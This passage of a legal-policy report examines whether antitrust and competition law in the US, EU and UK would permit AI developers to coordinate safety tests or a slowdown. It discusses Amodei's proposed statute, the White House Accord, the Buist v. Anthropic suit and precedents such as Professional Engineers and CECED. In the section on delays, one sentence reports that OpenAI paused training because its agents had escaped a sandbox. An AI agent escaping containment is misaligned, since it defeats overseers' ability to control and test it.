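| Urges developers to pause | Developers | None |

No current state AI law covers the conduct in the upper half of the table. A developer can publish its safety framework, report incidents and publish system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks, without consulting a rival. California and New York also require system cards, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The laws do protect developers in one small way, since a company that publishes a test result because the law requires it has not agreed with anyone to publish it.

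California's SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Suppose A, B and C all wrote that they would stop training whenever any of the three failed a test. The state could then penalise a developer that kept training. The penalty would resemble the enforcement of wine prices in *Midcal* more than a public order, because the state would be enforcing terms that private companies had chosen and no official had reviewed.

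### When European law excuses a company

EU competition law has a similar defence. In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice said that Article 101 does not apply if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or removes all scope for competition. Companies are still liable if the law leaves them some room to compete and they agree not to use it.

Suppose a member state bans the release of models with a certain hacking ability until 1 June. Developers that hold back their models until then are obeying the law. If they agree among themselves to wait until 1 September, Article 101 applies to the extra three months.

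Companies can also lose the defence. Italian law once required match manufacturers to join a consortium, which divided production among them. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must refuse to apply a national law that requires companies to break EU competition rules. The authority could not fine the manufacturers for what the law had forced them to do, but it could penalise them if they continued after its decision not to apply the law became final. A member state that wants a pause would therefore do better to set the terms itself than to order developers to negotiate them. The AI Office has an advantage here because its powers come from EU law.

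A US order might also help a developer in Europe more than a US exemption would. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), American exporters pointed to a US statute that exempted their export association from antitrust law. The Court of Justice found no conflict between US and European law, because the statute allowed the association but did not require it. A developer under a binding US order could at least argue that it could not obey both the order and European law, although the court did not decide whether that argument would succeed.

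The UK Competition Act 1998's ban on anticompetitive agreements does not apply to an agreement to the extent that the parties made it to comply with a legal requirement, but the UK has no AI safety regulator to issue such a requirement.

### Amodei's plan for a federal law

The most detailed proposal for such orders in the US comes from one of the companies that would have to obey them. Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His essay of 30 November set out five principles for a statute. The account below follows Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the plan:

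1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine each model. The government can block its release, its training or its internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors do.
4. Developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
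5. Developers cannot train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

All five measures would be mandatory, and none would require developers to agree with each other as long as the government sets the thresholds and the length of the wait. The plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, and Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

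The plan would leave some antitrust risk in place. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed. A state that ordered a longer wait could rely on *Parker*, but private companies could not. If Congress required 60 days and three developers agreed to wait 90, the extra 30 days would rest on an ordinary agreement between competitors.

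The plan currently binds nobody. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model from November until at least January. It chose both steps alone, so neither raises an antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

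### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred to invite companies to act rather than order them to. The commitments that Lina Khan criticised form the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The pact also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

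The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

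Everything on this list is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last item is worded even more weakly, since the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The companies run little antitrust risk by keeping these promises, because hiring an auditor does not reduce anyone's output. The risk would be much higher if they had agreed at the same meeting not to release new models before a set date. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, attended as a vice chair of the task force. His presence might make an FTC case unlikely, but under *Socony-Vacuum* it would be a weak defence against a suit by a state or a customer.

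### Can a safety regulator be trusted with competition?

A regulator that can order a pause can also protect the companies it regulates, which have more engineers and better information than it does and hire its former staff. *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) shows how little antitrust law can do about this. One company controlled more than 95% of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina. After a competitor arrived, the city passed rules that made new billboards hard to build, and the competitor alleged a secret deal between officials and the established company. The Supreme Court held that the city's decision was immune from antitrust liability even if such a deal existed. Antitrust law also generally allows companies to lobby for an order that harms their rivals.

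Capture would do more damage if the regulator had the last word than under a private agreement, which customers can sue over. Supporters of the regulator have to rely on other safeguards. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which is sensible after the Commerce Department's letter in June. If the regulator had to publish its reasons, a rival could ask a court to overturn an order that lacked evidence. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that developers cannot choose a lenient one. These measures would make capture harder but would not replace a competition authority's power to investigate.

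A safety regulator that doesn't understand the market could do similar harm without favouring anyone. Suppose it licenses two laboratories to test frontier models, and each test takes six weeks. If four large developers book the first places, a newcomer has to wait twelve weeks for its test to begin. A competition official would notice that delay, but a safety engineer might miss it.

When only incumbents can afford to comply with a rule, the usual remedy is to exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that lawmakers have tried to spare smaller developers by applying some AI laws only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but startups dispute that this frees them from the extra work. Anthropic wants to base thresholds on capability instead of computing power, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. That makes sense for safety, but it could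 eventually bring small developers under rules written for companies worth a trillion dollars.

A duty to consider competition would deal with some of this. Before making a rule, the regulator would have to estimate its effect on newcomers and choose the least restrictive of the equally safe options. It could then license more laboratories or reserve places for small developers, and it would still have the last word if safety required a rule that hurt them.

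From 1970, US law required the body that licensed nuclear plants for safety to also consider whether a new licence would create or maintain a situation inconsistent with antitrust law. The body used this power to make Alabama Power offer a smaller electricity cooperative a share in its new Farley plant. It had to ask the Attorney General for advice, and antitrust law continued to apply to the plant's owners. Congress ended the review for new applications in 2005.

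## The case for shared jurisdiction with a duty to consult

European law has taken the idea behind the US nuclear licensing review further. A regulator and a competition authority often both keep their powers but must consult each other when their cases overlap. The leading examples concern social media, postal services and payments rather than AI safety.

The argument for shared jurisdiction is that neither authority knows enough to decide alone. A competition official can see that a joint test would reveal a rival's launch date, but may not know whether the test would still work without that information. A safety official has the opposite problem. Two authorities are also harder for an industry to capture than one.

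### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook (now Meta) to stop linking people's accounts to data about their use of other websites and apps unless they consented. It held that Facebook had abused its dominant position, largely because its terms conflicted with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. But data protection authorities, not the Bundeskartellamt, enforce the GDPR, and the Irish authority takes the lead on Meta. Meta challenged the order in a Düsseldorf court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a competition authority could find a breach of the GDPR.

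In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a competition authority could find a breach of privacy law if it needed that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. Digital companies compete partly through their access to personal data, so a competition authority that had to ignore privacy law would miss an important part of how they compete. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, treated the breach as evidence of an abuse and based its order on competition law, so it had not taken over the privacy authorities' job.

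No EU legislation set out how the two kinds of authority should cooperate in such a case. The court derived the rules from the treaty duty of "sincere cooperation", which requires national authorities to help each other carry out EU law. What a competition authority must do depends on what the data protection authorities have done:

| Situation | What the competition authority must do |
|---|---|
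| A data protection authority or the Court of Justice has already ruled on the same or similar conduct | Follow that ruling on privacy law, but draw its own conclusions on competition law |
| The scope of an earlier ruling is unclear | Consult the data protection authority |
| A data protection authority is investigating the same or similar conduct | Consult, and establish whether to wait for the outcome |
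| Nobody has investigated, but the competition authority believes the conduct breaches privacy law | Consult, and establish whether to wait for a decision |
| The data protection authority has no objection, or does not reply within a reasonable time | Nothing more; it may continue its own case |

The data protection authority, in turn, must reply within a reasonable time, share what it knows, and disclose any plan to seek its own decision with its counterparts in other countries. The Bundeskartellamt appeared to have met its duty to consult. In October and November 2018 it had contacted the federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities. None of them was investigating similar facts, and none objected.

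The first row of the table matters most for AI developers. A regulator's ruling settles what its own law means but does not decide the competition case. Facebook's terms could have complied with the GDPR and still been an abuse of dominance.

### Two fines for the same conduct

Both authorities may also punish the company. In 2010 bpost, the Belgian postal company, changed its discounts for bulk mail. Firms that collect mail from many senders had earned discounts on their total volume, but bpost now counted each sender's mail separately. In July 2011 the Belgian postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million for discriminating between customers. In December 2012 the competition authority fined it almost €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discounts, after taking the first fine into account.

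A Brussels court annulled the first fine in 2016 because the discounts were not discriminatory. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone for an offence of which a court has acquitted them, so the annulment raised the question of whether bpost's second fine was for the same offence.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *bpost* (2022) judgment, the judges held that this ban applies whenever the facts are identical, even if the two laws protect different interests. But they allowed an exception where the laws have distinct and legitimate aims, on three conditions:

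- *Foreseeability.* Clear and precise rules let a company predict which conduct could bring two penalties, and that the authorities will coordinate.
- *Coordination.* The authorities coordinate their cases sufficiently and bring them close together in time.
- *Proportion.* The penalties together match the seriousness of the offences, and the second authority takes the first penalty into account.

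The court applied the second and third conditions fairly generously. Although the two decisions were almost 17 months apart, it saw signs that they were connected closely enough in time, because competition investigations are complex. It also did not think a larger second fine was disproportionate in itself. It left the Belgian court to check whether the authorities had coordinated.

Suppose two AI developers, each with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, agree to skip a safety test that the AI Act requires. The AI Office could seek up to €600 million from each, and a competition authority could seek up to €2 billion from each. The *bpost* conditions would limit the combined fines, but they would not help a developer whose cooperation the AI Office had welcomed, because that developer would face only the competition authority's fine.

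### How UK regulators share competition law

The UK has gone further and lets several authorities apply the same competition law. Eight sector regulators, including Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for financial services, can enforce the Competition Act 1998 in their own sectors alongside the CMA. Lawyers call this concurrent jurisdiction. *The Competition Act 1998 (Concurrency) Regulations 2014* (2014) allocate each case as follows:

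1. An authority that wants to act informs any other authority that may have jurisdiction.
2. The authorities agree which of them will take the case. Until they do, none of them may use its formal investigative powers.
3. If they cannot agree within a reasonable time, the CMA announces that it will decide. The others have five working days to comment, and the CMA must decide within ten.
4. The other authorities then stay out of the case unless it later changes hands.

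The CMA can decide to handle a case itself if it is satisfied that this would promote competition for the benefit of consumers. On the same ground, it can take over a case that a regulator has already started. It must first consult the regulator and, if the investigation is no longer secret, give the company at least ten working days to respond. The CMA loses this power once the regulator has given formal notice of its proposed decision.

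The UK therefore has a deadline and a final decision-maker, both of which the *Meta* rules lack. But the CMA decides only who will apply competition law, and it takes over cases on competition grounds alone. If Parliament created an AI safety regulator with concurrent powers, the CMA could take over a case about a joint test because it thought the regulator too lenient.

Concurrency can also reassure companies that want to cooperate. In January 2026 the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator said that, for now, they would not prioritise investigating a central access fee that an industry body was developing for a new kind of recurring payment. The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) explains that the CMA thought the two regulators were better placed to judge and did not intend to take a different position. It did not want legal uncertainty to deter useful collaboration.

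A safety regulator and the CMA could make the same kind of statement about a joint safety test. It should be easier to write, because competition authorities usually worry more about a common fee than about shared test results. Customers could still sue. Retailers are currently bringing claims worth more than £1 billion over Visa's and Mastercard's card fees.

There is little evidence of how these arrangements handle serious disagreement, because the regulators seldom use their competition powers. Only two of the eight did so in the year to March 2026. The regulators and the CMA together opened four competition investigations in the regulated sectors that year and found no infringements. In seven years they issued no decisions formally clearing or exempting an agreement, the kind of decision cautious AI developers would most want.

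### A forum without binding power

British regulators mostly coordinate on AI through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The CMA, Ofcom and the data protection regulator founded it in 2020, and the FCA became a full member in 2021. A March commentary in Mondaq (2026) linked the forum's importance to the UK's lack of firm AI rules, at a time when an AI bill looked unlikely.

The forum is voluntary and has no statutory basis. The DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022) require its members' chief executives to decide unanimously, and their decisions "cannot direct or compel" a member. The DRCF's plan for 2026/27, published in April (DRCF, 2026), includes research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks.

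The forum admits only independent public bodies with statutory powers to regulate digital services. The AI Security Institute has no such powers, so it could work with the forum on a project but could not join. If the institute thought a joint test valuable and the CMA thought it illegal, the forum could arrange a meeting, but the CMA would still be free to make its own decision.

### What the EU AI Act settles

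The AI Act contains little about competition law, but a recital states that the Act should not affect practices that competition law prohibits. Developers therefore cannot argue that the Act replaced Article 101 for safety agreements.

Article 74(2) contains the reporting duty that Pinsent Masons described. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires national market surveillance authorities to report information once a year to competition authorities and the Commission.

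This duty would do little to prevent a clash over frontier AI, for three reasons. Earlier drafts required reports "without delay", but under the final text a competition authority might learn about a six-week test months after it ended. Article 74(2) also does not require competition authorities to tell safety regulators about their cases. And the duty falls on national authorities, whereas the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains. The AI Office is more likely to hear about cooperation between frontier developers, but Article 74(2) does not require it to report anything.

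The Act also has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the AI Office and the Commission's competition department. It has no rules on which of them must consult the other, by when, or whose view prevails. The commissioners take formal decisions collectively, so they could settle a disagreement by a vote. That might be quick, but the Act contains no test for weighing safety against competition. If the commissioners decided not to open a competition case, they might never have to explain why.

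The Commission has more control over national competition authorities. Under the EU's procedural rules for competition cases, they lose the power to apply Article 101 to a case once the Commission opens its own proceedings. The Commission could open proceedings to stop 27 countries from reaching different answers about one safety agreement. It would still have to apply Article 101, and the AI Office's support for the agreement would not satisfy the four conditions of the exception.

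### A joint safety test under the Meta rules

Suppose developers A, B and C plan to spend six weeks testing each other's unreleased models for hacking ability. The AI Office supports the plan in writing. The Bundeskartellamt hears of it and worries that the testers will learn when their rivals intend to launch.

The *Meta* rules would probably extend to this case. The judgment concerned abuse of dominance and privacy law, but the court relied on a general treaty duty that is not specific to either. Van de Waerdt's *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a comment on the judgment, suggests that the same reasoning could also apply when the European Commission is the competition authority. The Bundeskartellamt would proceed like this:

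1. It asks whether it needs to interpret the AI Act. It might not, because it can object to an exchange of launch dates without deciding what the Act requires. But it would have to if the developers argued that the Act obliged them to run the test.
2. It checks whether the AI Office has already decided the point. It would have to follow a formal decision that the Act requires outside testing, but probably not a letter of support.
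3. If there is no decision, it consults the AI Office. It might ask whether independent evaluators could run the same test without giving rivals access to the models.
4. If the AI Office raises no objection, or does not answer within a reasonable time, the Bundeskartellamt continues.
5. It applies Article 101 itself. It can accept everything the AI Office has told it about the AI Act and still forbid the exchange.

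The two authorities would probably agree to let the test go ahead, provided that the testers work apart from the staff who plan products and nobody mentions launch dates. This compromise is possible because the AI Office does not need the information that worries the Bundeskartellamt.

A coordinated pause is different because the delay that makes it useful to a safety regulator is also what a competition authority objects to. The two could consult for months and understand each other fully without finding terms that both would accept.

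### Delay, deadlock and the missing tie-breaker

Consultation need not take long. The Bundeskartellamt issued its order about four months after it first contacted the privacy authorities in October 2018. But even four months is a long time in AI, and a test of an unreleased model might lose its purpose before the authorities finished consulting.

Litigation takes far longer. The Court of Justice ruled more than four years after the order, and the case then had to go back to the Düsseldorf court. While the case was pending, Meta negotiated with the authority and introduced a new accounts centre, which the Bundeskartellamt's *CJEU decision in Facebook proceeding* called an important step. AI developers would likewise have to decide whether to run or drop a test years before a court told them which authority was right.

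Deadlock is possible too. If a regulator does not reply, the *Meta* rules let the competition authority carry on, so the regulator cannot block a case by staying silent. The judgment is less clear about what happens when a regulator objects. The authorities must work out whether the competition authority has to wait for a decision, but the court set no limit on the wait. If the AI Office objected and then opened a slow inquiry of its own, it might hold up the competition case for years. Legislators could prevent this by copying the UK's limit of ten working days and stating what happens when it expires.

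Developers would find it harder to deal with two authorities that have consulted properly and still disagree. The AI Office's support would not protect them, since the Court of Justice, in a case against Deutsche Telekom, has applied competition law even to prices that a telecoms regulator had approved. Developers with good lawyers would obey the stricter authority and cancel the test. The competition authority would therefore usually get its way, although neither formally outranks the other.

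A statute could name someone to decide when the two regulators disagree. But naming the safety regulator would give it the last word, and naming the competition authority would leave developers roughly where they are now. Ministers could decide instead, as they sometimes do when they override merger control to protect a bank, but they might favour a national champion over both safety and competition.

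A duty to consult would achieve less in the United States. Congress could require CAISI and the FTC to agree on a joint test before either took a position, which would probably prevent some mistakes. But any state attorney general or subscriber could still sue over the test without consulting anyone.

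## Can safety justify an agreement between rivals to slow down?

Four subscribers have already sued over an alleged slowdown pact. Their case raises the question of whether a court may weigh safety against lost competition at all, which is the legal point on which the five positions differ most. If it may, developers could defend a carefully designed pause under existing law; otherwise, they need a statute or a government order.

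### Buist v. Anthropic

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* in federal court in the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026. They are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They want triple damages and an injunction.

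Cartels usually hide. The plaintiffs say this one was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, sets out the sequence they rely on:

- On 12 September Dario Amodei's essay called for "industry-wide coordination" and limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that this would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage".
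- Within about an hour Elon Musk, SpaceXAI's chief executive, reposted the proposal with the words "Dario is right". Sam Altman then wrote that he agreed with Amodei, and said OpenAI would take the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path and linked it to a standards body he had proposed in July.
- On 14 September Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".
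- On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks.

The public record shows that the executives endorsed Amodei's essay, but not that they made a deal. The plaintiffs allege that the executives did, and that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July, but they have produced no minutes or messages from the group.

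Stan points out that the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies invented the danger. Huamani reported that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. So the companies cannot win just by proving that their concern about safety was sincere.

By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies. None had yet responded, and the court had not certified a class. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, is scheduled for 23 December.

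### Whether the companies agreed to anything

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), phone and internet subscribers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and it threw the case out because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. A complaint showing only that four executives share an opinion about AI would not meet that test.

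The best precedent for the plaintiffs is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter, and demanded that they make other cinemas charge a minimum price for tickets. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had spoken to each other, but the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan depended on all of them. Amodei's essay was also an invitation, and each rival could tell that the others were reading it.

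But the distributors acted on their letter. Altman committed OpenAI only to the first step of Amodei's plan, which brings in outside evaluators and doesn't limit anyone's output. The limits on progress come in the second step, and none of the quoted replies mentions a limit, a date or a model. Hassabis endorsed a standards body, which could operate without slowing anyone down.

The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by AI employees, but antitrust law generally protects petitions to the government, which limits how much the statement helps them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a petition to Washington with more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic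 later backed the statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck.

The signatories' admission that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone could still hurt the companies. When a company does something that would harm it unless its rivals did the same, courts treat that as evidence of an agreement. If a developer now slowed down, plaintiffs could quote the statement to show that it would not have done so alone.

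The working group is the plaintiffs' most promising evidence because it involves private contact between rivals. Its members may have discussed only test methods and incident reports, but if they compared training schedules, the plaintiffs' case would be much stronger. The claim against SpaceXAI is the weakest, because Lehane named only the other three companies and the public evidence against SpaceXAI is largely Musk's post.

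### Whether anything slowed down, and who lost money

An agreement can violate the Sherman Act before anyone carries it out, but private plaintiffs who want damages must also prove that it harmed them. These plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei published his essay. According to Levine, they concede that the products show no effect yet, because development takes months. They argue that the agreement has already changed what each company has reason to invest in and release.

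OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training since then. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running them safely. Anthropic has put off its next training run until at least January. Both companies can explain their delays without an agreement, OpenAI by the escape and Anthropic by its own policy. To prove an agreement, the plaintiffs would need internal documents, such as a message showing that Anthropic's managers approved the delay because they knew OpenAI would also wait.

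The plaintiffs call their loss a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same price each month but get a worse model than competition would have produced. The theory is sound, since a worse product at the same price is in effect a price rise, but the amount is much harder to prove. An expert witness would have to estimate how good Claude would have been by, say, March 2027 without the agreement, and what the difference was worth to a subscriber who mostly uses it to write emails. AI progress is too uneven to estimate the missing improvement from last year's pace.

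An injunction requires less proof than damages, because the Clayton Act allows one against a threatened loss. The plaintiffs could therefore end an agreement without showing that it had already harmed them. For a developer that thinks a pause is necessary, losing the agreement could be worse than paying damages.

### Why US courts will not hear that competition is dangerous

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the companies will want to argue that competition itself is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

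The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and leave the public with unsafe buildings and bridges. As Felstead recounts, the court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

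The court held that it was not for judges to say whether the engineers were right about safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The rule of reason therefore lets a defendant argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition is unreasonable. The court also rejected the claim that some work is too dangerous for the ordinary rule, saying that exceptions for "potentially dangerous goods and services" would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

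This is a serious obstacle for AI developers, because Anthropic's case for a joint pause is very close to the engineers' argument. Both rest on the claim that rivalry pushes careful firms to take risks they would rather avoid. Even a developer that escapes the per se rule could not make that argument.

Felstead suggests that courts might treat frontier AI more leniently because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The second reason is weaker, since a bridge collapse also kills people who never hired an engineer, and the court knew that when it ruled in 1978. The scale of the harm is a stronger reason, but nothing in the 1978 opinion suggests that a large enough danger changes the rule. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about payments to college athletes, the court again refused to relax the Sherman Act for social objectives unrelated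 to competition. A trial judge would therefore find it hard to relax it for AI.

### Ways round the engineers' case

The 1978 opinion left room for some self-regulation by accepting that a profession's rules may sometimes promote competition. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* builds on this, noting that the Supreme Court has applied the rule of reason to some professional self-regulation that the per se rule would otherwise have condemned.

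In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a lower court had too quickly condemned the association's limits on how dentists could advertise discounts and the quality of their work. Patients cannot easily check a dentist's claims, so limits on misleading advertising might help them choose. The association eventually won.

AI customers have a similar problem, because few of them can tell whether a model is safe. A common format for test results, or a minimum standard for safeguards, would help them compare products. This argument from product quality supports much joint testing and standard-setting. It gives little support to a pause, since customers cannot choose a model that nobody sells. At most, it supports holding back a model that customers would regret buying, such as one that leaks their passwords.

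Rivals could also defend an agreement as an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that is subordinate to a lawful joint project and no broader than the project needs. Suppose three developers run a six-week test for biological risks, and each promises not to release the model it has submitted until the test ends. A court might well accept that promise, because without it the models could change while evaluators were testing them. The same reasoning would not cover a promise to stop training other models or to wait another three months after the test. Nor would it cover a bare agreement to pause, because there would be no joint project for the restraint to serve.

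The companies might also claim to have created a new product. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers licensed their songs together for a single fee. They were setting a price jointly, but the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule because no composer could offer such a licence alone. AI developers might create something comparable, such as a shared safety certificate that persuades hospitals to buy models they would otherwise avoid. The developers would then sell more, and antitrust courts care most about output. But the certificate would not justify an agreement to withhold uncertified models from customers who want them.

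All three routes work by presenting safety as something customers value. None of them covers the benefit people want from a pause, which is a lower risk of disaster for everyone.

### Where European law lets safety in

EU law has two places for public aims of this kind, though the Court of Justice has recently made one of them smaller.

In *Wouters* (2002), the court upheld a Dutch bar rule that forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but it fell outside the ban on anticompetitive agreements because the bar could reasonably think it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules that two swimmers had challenged. In such cases, a restriction falls outside the ban if it follows from a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires, and nobody has to show that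 customers gained.

AI developers would like that test, but in three judgments about sport on 21 December 2023, including *European Superleague Company*, the court held that *Wouters* cannot justify an agreement that restricts competition by object. Limits on output usually fall into that category, even when the parties mean well. In 2008, Ireland's main beef processors argued that their plan to cut capacity would rescue a struggling industry. The court replied that an agreement can have an anticompetitive object even if it also pursues legitimate aims.

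*Wouters* might still protect a body that writes safety rules for all developers, provided the rules do not limit output by object. The cases so far have mostly concerned professional and sporting bodies, which are quite different from four companies competing for the same subscribers.

That leaves the exception in Article 101(3), where Hua and Belfield expected safety to count. The court confirmed in the 2023 judgments that restrictions by object can still qualify. Whether a pause would qualify depends largely on whose benefits count. Under the sustainability chapter of the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, companies may count benefits to society at large, but only the share that goes to customers in the affected market, and those customers must substantially overlap with the people who benefit. The chapter's reasoning would carry over to AI safety, though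 it was not written for that purpose.

### Smog, washing machines and diesel engines

Competition authorities have already judged agreements between rivals about the quality of their products. Three of these agreements concerned pollution, which, like an AI disaster, harms people who never bought the product.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices that reduce smog. The carmakers had agreed to share their patents on these devices without charging royalties, and presented this as public-spirited cooperation. The department alleged that they had also agreed to install the devices only on common dates, and had used the arrangement to delay them. No carmaker could gain by inventing a better device or lose by being slow. The companies settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a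 court order that ended the arrangement.

The European Commission allowed the washing-machine agreement in 1999. CECED, the trade association for household appliance makers, included nearly all the manufacturers and importers that sold in the EU. They agreed to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient machines, which accounted for about a tenth of sales. The Commission found that this restricted competition, because customers lost some of the cheaper models, but it granted an exemption. Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months. The Commission also estimated the benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost, and said these would have been enough even if individual buyers had gained nothing.

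In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group about €875 million. Engineers from those companies and Daimler had met for years to discuss AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. By doing so, each company assured the others that it would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel that concerned only technical development, with no agreement on prices or customers. It did not object to the same companies' work on a standard filler neck for the tanks.

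The washing-machine makers agreed to withdraw their least efficient products, but each could still build a more efficient machine than its rivals. The diesel carmakers agreed to limit how clean their engines would be, so a company that could do better had promised not to. The US carmakers allegedly agreed not to introduce improvements before set dates. Openness also mattered. CECED submitted its agreement to the Commission for approval, while the diesel talks came to light only because Daimler reported them.

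A pause can be a floor or a ceiling, depending on what ends it. If developers agree not to release any model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, the agreement is a floor, much like CECED's. A company that fixes the problem in three weeks can launch in three weeks, so it has good reason to do the safety work quickly. If everyone agrees instead to wait until 1 June, the agreement is a ceiling. A company that finishes in three weeks can't launch any earlier, which weakens the incentive to make models safe. Amodei's "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" could be either, depending on what "unchecked" means.

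Even the better version is harder to defend than CECED's agreement. The washing-machine makers gave up old, inefficient models, while AI developers would hold back their newest and most capable ones. The Commission could also calculate CECED's benefits from metered electricity use, but no such measurement exists for the risk of an AI disaster.

### A two-month delay in numbers

An invented example shows how much depends on which benefits count. Four developers agree to delay their next models by two months. Together they have 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, or $400 million over the two months. If the delay makes the service worth 10% less than subscribers paid, the subscribers lose $40 million. A US court would triple that to $120 million in damages.

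Suppose the developers also use the delay to fix a flaw that would have let thieves steal $25 million from subscribers, and to reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a cyberattack that would cost the world $500 billion. The lower risk of an attack has an expected benefit of $500 million. Subscribers would bear a tenth of the losses from an attack, so their share of that benefit is $50 million.

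| Legal test | Benefits that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US per se rule | None | The developers pay $120 million |
| US rule of reason | At most $25 million, as a better product | The benefit is smaller than the $40 million loss, so they probably pay $120 million |
| *Wouters* | The test asks about necessity and does not add up benefits | Probably unavailable, because the agreement limits output |
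| Article 101(3), under the 2023 guidelines | $75 million: the $25 million and the subscribers' $50 million | Subscribers gain more than they lose |
| Article 101(3), on the broader reasoning in CECED | $525 million | Society gains about 13 times what subscribers lose |

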